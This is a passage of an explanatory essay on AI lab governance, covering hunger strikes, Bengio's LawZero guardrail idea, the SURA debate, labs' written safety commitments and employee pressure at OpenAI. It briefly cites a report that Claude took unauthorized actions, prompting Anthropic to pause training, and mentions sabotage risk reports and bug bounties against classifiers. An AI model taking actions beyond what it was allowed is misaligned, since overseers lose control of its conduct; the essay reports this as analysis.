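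Neither company agreed during the strikes. Anthropic's refusal was predictable, because Reichstadter was asking it to give up its business. DeepMind's silence is more revealing, because the promise Trazzi requested would have bound it only if all its rivals made the same promise. Even a conditional promise has some drawbacks, though. Investors might take it as a sign of doubt, and reporters would keep asking what counted as agreement.

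### Bengio's letter and LawZero

On 8 October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, Bengio published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had studied his work. He told them that if they truly prioritised safety, they should leave the frontier AI companies.

Bengio (2026) draws on his own self-deception in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a fix first. He could not keep this up after ChatGPT's release in 2022. He asks lab employees to consider whether they are reasoning the same way.

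Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay, and concedes that they have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". He thinks this isn't enough, because safety work at the companies has not slowed the race much and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejects the companies' reasons for racing. Each American lab claims it must get ahead of China, and that it alone would use the technology morally. Bengio answers that no company and neither country is ready to build it safely.

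He had made the same point two weeks earlier in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, saying of the companies, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He did not expect them to slow down voluntarily, and he wanted governments to license frontier AI, require liability insurance, and make developers show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it.

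Bengio presents LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025, as an alternative for researchers who leave the labs. Fortune (2025) reported that it started with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Bengio puts this at more than $200 million and says he has a plan to raise billions more. The government funding is large for a safety organisation, but it is only about a seventh of one percent of what Anthropic had raised by then.

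LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, which would learn only to explain and predict. Today's chatbots learn to imitate people and then to please them, while agents learn to achieve goals. If a Scientist AI's training data included a company's claim that a drug was safe, it would take this only as evidence that the company said so and look for the best explanation, which might be that the drug was safe or that the company wanted to sell it. Bengio compares this to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. A Scientist AI would answer questions with probabilities, keep no memory from one question to the next and have no goals of its own.

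Its first use would be as a guardrail. Suppose an ordinary AI agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to switch off a security system. The Scientist AI would estimate how likely this was to cause harm, and other software would block the action if the risk was too high. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio explained that he also hopes to build safe agents on the same foundation. More recently he has argued that he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice, and worry that the labs will build something dangerous before LawZero finishes.

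A guardrail protects people only if whoever runs the agent installs it, and the frontier labs run the most capable agents. LawZero will need either the labs' cooperation or a law that forces them to use its work, and Bengio doubts that such laws will come in time. Like LawZero, OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders, but it gave up that structure when it found out how much computing power cost. Government money may protect LawZero from the same pressure, if governments are willing to pay the billions Bengio says he needs.

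### Refusing on other grounds

Some AI ethics scholars do not accept the argument about extinction but still keep their distance from the labs. They are more concerned with the harms AI already does and the power of the companies that sell it. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she clashed with managers over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models that covered biased training data, the environmental costs of training, and fluent text that misleads people. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to do research independently of large technology companies.

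Other researchers refused Google's money in response. Luke Stark, who studies the ethics of AI, turned down a $60,000 award from the company in 2021, and the groups Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP stopped accepting its sponsorship. They objected to lending their reputations to a company that they believed had punished a critic for doing the job it hired her to do. Ellen's complaint about safety-washing is similar.

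These scholars disagree with MIRI about nearly everything else. When the Future of Life Institute called for its pause in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper objected that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted people from exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many critics also suspect that labs warn about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood this distrust, but that independent experts had documented the dangerous behaviour.

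The ethicists' objection doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. If Anthropic proved that its models would always obey the company, Yudkowsky would have much less reason to oppose it, but someone worried about corporate power might have more.

The two groups can still campaign together. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious organisations. Ellen also combines the two sets of concerns and urges lab employees to reveal what copyrighted or illegal material their companies have trained on. Publishers could use that evidence in lawsuits now, without having to prove that AI might escape human control.

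### Who would take the jobs?

The usual reply to people who refuse to work at the labs is that someone less careful will take the job. One reader told Ellen that the replacement would be less skilled and less motivated by safety, while the lab would go on safety-washing nearly as well. The reader also thought that beliefs spread within an organisation, so a lab full of worried people would take the danger more seriously. They even recommended capabilities jobs, because colleagues would find an alarmed engineer harder to dismiss than a safety specialist who talks about extinction.

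80,000 Hours, which recommends lab jobs to some of its readers, also disagreed with Ellen. Ellen had complained that its job board described product engineering and IT support posts at the labs as "handpicked" to tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings Ellen had flagged and kept most of the rest.

Someone else asked Ellen why it would be worse for effective altruists to fill these posts than for other people to. Ellen replied that people should think about what they can do as a community rather than individually. One engineer who turns down Anthropic makes little difference, just like one protester. But if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs and explained why, the labs would lose talent and respectability. Ellen would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs, because they would build AI more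 slowly and do less to reassure politicians.

This is a fair answer to the argument about individual replacement, but it makes the strategy depend on more people refusing than have so far. If a few dozen people refuse, the labs will hire others, and their staff will be slightly less worried about safety than before. If most of the field refuses, the labs lose much more, but so does anyone relying on a small safety team to catch a dangerous model. The people most likely to join a boycott are those most worried about the risks, so a partial boycott could leave the labs with the least careful staff without slowing them down much.

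### Losing critics on the inside

People who refuse lab jobs also can't protest as employees. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Politicians would have found the same statement easier to ignore if a thousand outsiders had signed it instead.

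Rogero accepts that someone inside a lab should be ready to sound the alarm, but doubts that a new recruit would be much use. Labs will probably keep their most alarming information among senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company will keep them away from sensitive work afterwards, so they may wait too long for better evidence. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. Ellen wants employees to speak up much earlier, about harms that courts can already deal with.

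Rogero and Ellen would both rather have people quit than stay quiet, and quitting can get attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation. But Coxon could resign from Anthropic only because he had worked there. If a movement persuaded everyone to refuse lab jobs from the start, there would be no more such resignations. Bengio's advice to leave avoids this problem for a while because it is addressed to people already at the labs.

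### Could anyone stop?

Many people reject a halt because they think it is impossible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury believes America can't pause because China won't. To counter this argument, MIRI has compiled statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, and concludes that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. But a willingness to talk doesn't mean that China would accept a halt, and only a serious offer would show whether it would.

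Under MIRI's draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, which is below most estimates for GPT-4, and monitor large groups of AI chips. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI thought these measures would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but admitted that the political will did not exist and that better training methods could weaken the agreement. The ban on research is therefore essential, but it is also the hardest part to enforce because inspectors can monitor chips more easily than research.

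Others fear that a halt to AI development would go too far or never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She compares worrying that humanity might never restart AI to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again.

Scott Alexander supports a global halt but objects to asking safety-minded people to stop on their own, a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA) in an autumn 2026 essay. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures where the race continues. In those futures, the most careful companies need to be near the front and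 to have safety-minded staff. On this view, telling those staff to quit makes a pause more likely but lowers the chance of survival if the race continues, which is the more likely case.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks a few more resignations could help even if the race continues, and he expects reasonable forms of the strategy to do more good than harm. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Alexander's fallback is functionally the same as the most nationalistic case for racing, because under both, the good guys should build powerful AI before the bad guys do. This similarity is a good reason to distrust anyone who uses the argument about their own company, but it doesn't settle what a careful lab should do if its rivals won't stop.

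The refusers have an answer that requires less sacrifice than closing a lab for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposes that one frontier lab stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else follows. He thinks Alexander's objections fail against this kind of pause. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, without negotiating a definition with its competitors. It would lose some of its lead, but would find out whether its rivals meant what they said about wanting to slow down.

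Irving doesn't think a pause conditional on rivals pausing would necessarily be easier to win than an unconditional one. A lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really pausing, and he doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

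## Do the labs keep their written commitments?

Trazzi went on hunger strike to get a promise, and Irving's proposal would test whether rival labs mean what they say. The labs have already put many safety promises in writing, and they have kept a fair number of the easy ones. They rewrote most of the harder ones, or stopped mentioning them, before anyone could show that a lab had broken them.

### DeepMind's ethics board

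Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly on condition that it create an ethics board for the company. Popular Science covered the deal at the time in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* and said it had no idea what this condition meant. According to The Guardian, the board was supposed to prevent abuse of the technology, and the public learned of the board only through a leak. The magazine feature *DeepMind and Google* later described a signed agreement that would give the board control of any AGI DeepMind built. That is a strong promise, but it would apply only once DeepMind had AGI, and outsiders could not read the agreement.

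Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. But senior staff cited the board as part of the company's effort to "lead the way" on ethics.

DeepMind's founders asked Google for legal independence as well as independent oversight. They wanted a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In April 2021, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted on Slashdot, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, gives a financial reason for this outcome. Google had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses.

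Executives who work for Google are badly placed to restrain it, which is presumably why the founders asked for a board. Google can still say that it promised a board and that DeepMind has one. Outsiders can't tell whether Google broke the agreement without seeing its text.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

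In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if the rival was ahead and close to building AGI. Few companies have ever made such a promise, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival met the conditions. OpenAI also had little to lose in 2018, when it had no product to sell. It had much more to lose by 2026, when it had a very large business and the safety-minded Anthropic was one of its main competitors.

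OpenAI has never invoked the clause. Euronews (2026) reported that the new statement of principles OpenAI published in April 2026 doesn't mention stepping aside for anyone. In the statement, OpenAI calls itself a much larger force in the world now. Altman has also offered a different remedy for the race. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. He told Steven Levy something similar in 2015, before the Charter existed.

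OpenAI didn't clearly break this promise, since it can still argue that no rival has met the conditions. But insiders say the Charter no longer guides what the company does, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

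The team never got close to that, half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics chips, as Quartz also reported. The *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. It did not publicly explain why the team hadn't received the chips.

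Even this promise could be read in two ways. It could mean that the team would have a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips to use throughout the four years, or that OpenAI had to provide a fixed amount of computing before July 2027 and could leave most of it until the end. On either reading, the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that power then grew tenfold, the team's share of the total would fall to 2% without OpenAI breaking the promise.

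It is unlikely to have grown that much in ten months, though, so the ambiguity doesn't excuse OpenAI. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the computing power later, it would also have needed to keep the team. The 20% figure did at least give employees something specific to complain about, and reporters would have had no story if OpenAI had promised only "substantial resources".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

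In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of its kind. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached the next level, Anthropic had to have that level's safeguards ready.

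In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. "Implicitly" is an odd word to use in the document's most important promise. Anthropic also made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

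#### Pauses done right, or risk management done wrong?

That autumn, safety researchers argued about what Anthropic had offered. Evan Hubinger, who worked on alignment there, called scaling policies like Anthropic's "pauses done right". He argued that people who demand a pause often don't say what would end it, while a scaling policy names both the ability that would trigger a pause and the safeguards that would end it. He added that labs might agree to such terms while the pause was still hypothetical, and that governments could later make them law.

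Siméon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, replied that these policies were risk management done wrong. Companies in more dangerous industries usually first state how much risk they will accept, ideally as a number, and then show that they are below it. Campos argued that because Anthropic had not set such a limit, it could call almost any safeguard adequate.

Holden Karnofsky, who had developed the idea of scaling policies with METR, later said that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to make labs build safeguards faster and to test rules that governments could copy. In its original proposal, METR suggested that companies allow themselves an exception if their rivals rushed ahead. Hubinger was defending the policies as pauses, but Karnofsky didn't expect them to cause many pauses.

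#### Small failures and one real success

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found only minor failures, which it still lists on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed its tests to leave the required safety margin for larger models.

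To Anthropic's credit, it disclosed that it had missed a testing deadline by three days. It then changed the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may be true, but a deadline puts little pressure on a company that can double it after missing it.

The policy's best result came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with limited expertise make biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, which are AI systems that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones, and stronger protection against theft of the model. In its own assessment, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop these safeguards.

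Karnofsky's account makes it fairly believable that a written policy helped Anthropic block dangerous answers. The work involved many departments that had other priorities, and the classifiers also blocked some customers' harmless requests. Safety staff could point to a published requirement when colleagues were busy. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth all the effort, but he thinks Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy.

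Anthropic also eased two of its requirements. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, including warning tests for it, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, it had described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy "outdated". Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, although an employee with access to the model is one of the more obvious security risks.

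#### Exceptions for careless rivals

In 2024, the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) widened the original emergency exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did this, it would also press the US government to regulate the danger.

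OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might reduce its own requirements if another developer built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

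OpenAI's conditions were somewhat stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival, while OpenAI had to wait for the event itself. OpenAI also had to stay a little safer than the rival, and Anthropic's exception set no such minimum. That minimum is not demanding if the rival is the most careless lab in the world.

Both exceptions rest on the idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger a company adds to the danger that already exists. This makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can get help with a weapon from one lab's model, another lab protects fewer people by blocking the same request. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because another model that might escape adds its own danger, however badly the first lab behaved.

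#### Version 3.0

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections remained Anthropic's own commitments, but security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic said it would "strive to advance" the industry recommendations but no longer promised to meet them alone.

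The pledge had become harder to keep because the higher levels were getting close. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years. Security researchers at RAND had described the highest level of protection as "currently not possible".

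Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist. This supports much of Campos's criticism. A rule that requires a company to stop at a certain point is hard to enforce if the company can't tell whether it has reached that point.

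Karnofsky added that the pledge was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could do Anthropic enormous damage, so he felt strong pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he thinks it will be easier to write an honest report without that penalty.

That is a good argument against the old policy, but it would also apply to almost any promise with a serious penalty. An outside body, rather than the people with the most to lose, could have judged whether a model had crossed the threshold.

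Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest admission to a promise the company would not keep. They still think the pledge had some value, because releasing a model without the required safeguards would have caused a scandal, and a real pause would have shown publicly that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They think a report that describes the risk as unacceptable but defends the release won't have the same effect. They also thought Anthropic could have offered less demanding promises in exchange, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and they worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse.

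Anthropic changed the policy openly and gave its reasons, which is more than OpenAI did for the Superalignment team. But people had relied on the pledge, and some of them now trust the company's other promises less. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

#### What replaced the pledge

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals. The company calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, which he says he would finish faster by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

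Anthropic has done well by this standard so far. It published its first Risk Report with the new policy and a second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. By April it had launched the experimental security projects it had promised, though launching a project is an easy goal to meet.

A better example is Anthropic's plan to find weaknesses in its own classifiers. In February it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method at least as good as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways past the safeguards. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it had run since April. However, Anthropic ran both the system and the bounties, and judged the result itself.

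Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them in 2026. The latest version listed is 3.4, in force since July (Anthropic 2026). Some of the changes strengthened the policy. For example, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

#### Pausing without a promise

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the new policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though the company was uncertain.

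Under version 3.0, meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its own roadmap. Anthropic has reworded the threshold since 2023, so it doesn't exactly match any in the original policy. But the nearest old equivalent came with the security requirements that Karnofsky thought nobody could meet without a pause. Anthropic dropped the pledge less than nine months before it would probably have mattered.

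On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company had also halted some training earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

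These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that a company without a pledge would never stop, or with Anthropic's argument that stopping alone makes little sense. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was arguing in June that a credible slowdown needed several leading labs in several countries to stop together and check on one another. Mowshowitz read its October filing as saying that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, it would not pace itself alone, but a month later it was holding back models on its own.

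The November pause is narrower than the old pledge, which covered training as well as release. Anthropic can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, and it can end the pause at any time. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time.

### Promises to governments

Labs have also made joint promises at the request of governments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists firms from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia among them. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring and managing severe risks. Tech Monitor reported that they also promised to stop developing anything whose risks they could not mitigate. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit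 2024* (2024).

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 signatories have published a framework. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Six have published nothing that qualifies: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

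The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and it seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their frameworks in the week or so before it. But publishing was the easier part of the Seoul promise. METR's list doesn't measure how good the frameworks are, and a company can publish a weak one. The list also doesn't show whether any of the 12 companies would stop work on a dangerous model.

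The earlier White House commitments were broader. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration about testing, security and public trust, and nine more had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The commitment to research societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company advanced AI safety research and whether it protected children. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

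The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

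A zero in this study doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft, and some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. High scores also need caution, since OpenAI came first for a period that includes the months when it was reportedly refusing chips to the Superalignment team.

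The wording of the commitments also made them hard to break. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never overtook the leaders could have signed and done nothing. The White House set up no way to check what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify exactly what counts as fulfilling them, suit the kind of company that signs, and require a public report, perhaps six months later. They especially want companies to explain what they changed because of the commitments, since a company can score well for things it was already doing.

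### Which promises last?

| Promise | How precise | Deadline | Cost when it mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board for DeepMind, 2014 | Terms secret | None known | Google's control of DeepMind | Board mostly of Google executives |
| OpenAI to assist a safer rival, 2018 | Example trigger only | None | Most of its business | Never invoked, absent from 2026 principles |
| 20% of computing power for Superalignment, 2023 | A number, but ambiguous | Four years | Scarce chips | Reportedly far short |
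| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2023 | Fairly detailed | Before a model needed them | Staff time and annoyed customers | In place by May 2025 |
| Anthropic to pause if safeguards lag, 2023 | Vague at higher levels | None | Possibly years of delay | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Safety frameworks, Seoul, 2024 | Publish a document | February 2025 | Low | 12 of 20 published |
| Anthropic's red-teaming goal, 2026 | Measurable | January 2027 | Research effort | Met early |

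How burdensome a commitment was explains more of this record than how precise it was or whether it had a deadline. No lab in the table kept a written promise that would have made it lose its competitive position. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes this point about Anthropic in its title, and it applies to the other labs too. The ASL-3 safeguards are the best exception, because Anthropic accepted a real burden to meet them, though the company says it achieved them "at reasonable costs".

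Precise commitments helped outsiders notice failures more than they helped labs avoid them. OpenAI's 20% promise was one of the most exact in the table, and OpenAI badly failed to keep it. Deadlines have a mixed record as well. Several companies hurried to publish before the Paris summit, but eight of the 20 still don't have a proper framework. Anthropic missed one of its own deadlines. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to choose three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but six months later Anthropic still listed only four directors in total.

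It is hard to separate how precise a promise is from how easy it is to keep. Labs can usually write easy promises more precisely because they already know how to keep them. Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail when it was only one step away, but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined. Labs that set their own goals can also choose ones they expect to meet. Asking for more precision would therefore not necessarily improve their behaviour, and might just lead them to make easier promises. There are also too few cases for statistics, and broken promises get more attention than kept ones. For example, hardly anyone noticed in February 2026 when Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor.

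Nobody knows whether an outside checker would have kept the labs from breaking their expensive promises, because no checker had the power to demand records. METR, for instance, could have asked OpenAI how many chips it had allocated to the Superalignment team, but OpenAI could have refused to answer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also covers its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can keep revising its Responsible Scaling Policy much as before.

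## Can employees change what a lab does?

People who knew the Superalignment team's work told reporters that OpenAI had fallen far short of its 20% promise to the team, which is how outsiders know. Insiders are often the first to see a lab break a promise, and no lab could train its next model if enough of them left. Since 2023 some directors and employees have tried to use their power to make labs more careful, with mixed results. But in the largest show of employee power so far, OpenAI's staff forced out most of the directors who had fired Sam Altman.

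### The board that fired Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the company's mission rather than to investors. A majority of its six directors could dismiss the chief executive without consulting Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company. On 17 November four of them fired Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist.

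It is debatable whether this was a dispute about safety. Toner later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about an AI breakthrough shortly before the firing, and two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later cited that report in a letter to Altman. But a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that they came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. These accounts are compatible, since a board can hardly oversee safety if it doesn't believe what the chief executive tells it.

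The directors could legally fire Altman, but they gave staff and investors almost no explanation for firing him. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the firing. The board approached Dario Amodei about running OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, but he declined.

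Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their board seats, and Fortune (2024) describes them as the directors focused on AGI safety.

Employees signed the staff letter for reasons other than opposition to safety. They had seen no evidence against Altman and feared that the company would collapse, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The directors might have kept more support if they had given examples of what Altman had done. Still, they could not have run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers, whatever their legal powers.

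### The Superalignment resignations

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

*Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* preserves the reply Brockman posted for himself and Altman. He thanked Leike and argued that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance before it was popular, and helped pioneer tests for catastrophic dangers. These were fair points about OpenAI's past, but Leike had complained about its current priorities.

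OpenAI disbanded the team. Weeks later it set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on critical safety decisions (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). VentureBeat noted that the committee included many of OpenAI's directors, and that the company announced it when it said it had begun training its next frontier model. Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair, and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release.

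A committee that can delay a release without the chief executive's vote is a real improvement on one that he leads. The resignations probably helped cause this change, though members of Congress and former employees had also been pressing OpenAI that summer. But Leike had asked for more computing power for alignment research, which a committee that reviews finished models doesn't provide.

The departures also left fewer people at OpenAI to raise objections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was fit to publish. These are a critic's estimates, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request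 for comment.

### The exit agreements

Kokotajlo had resigned that April, after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI expected departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he thought his stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

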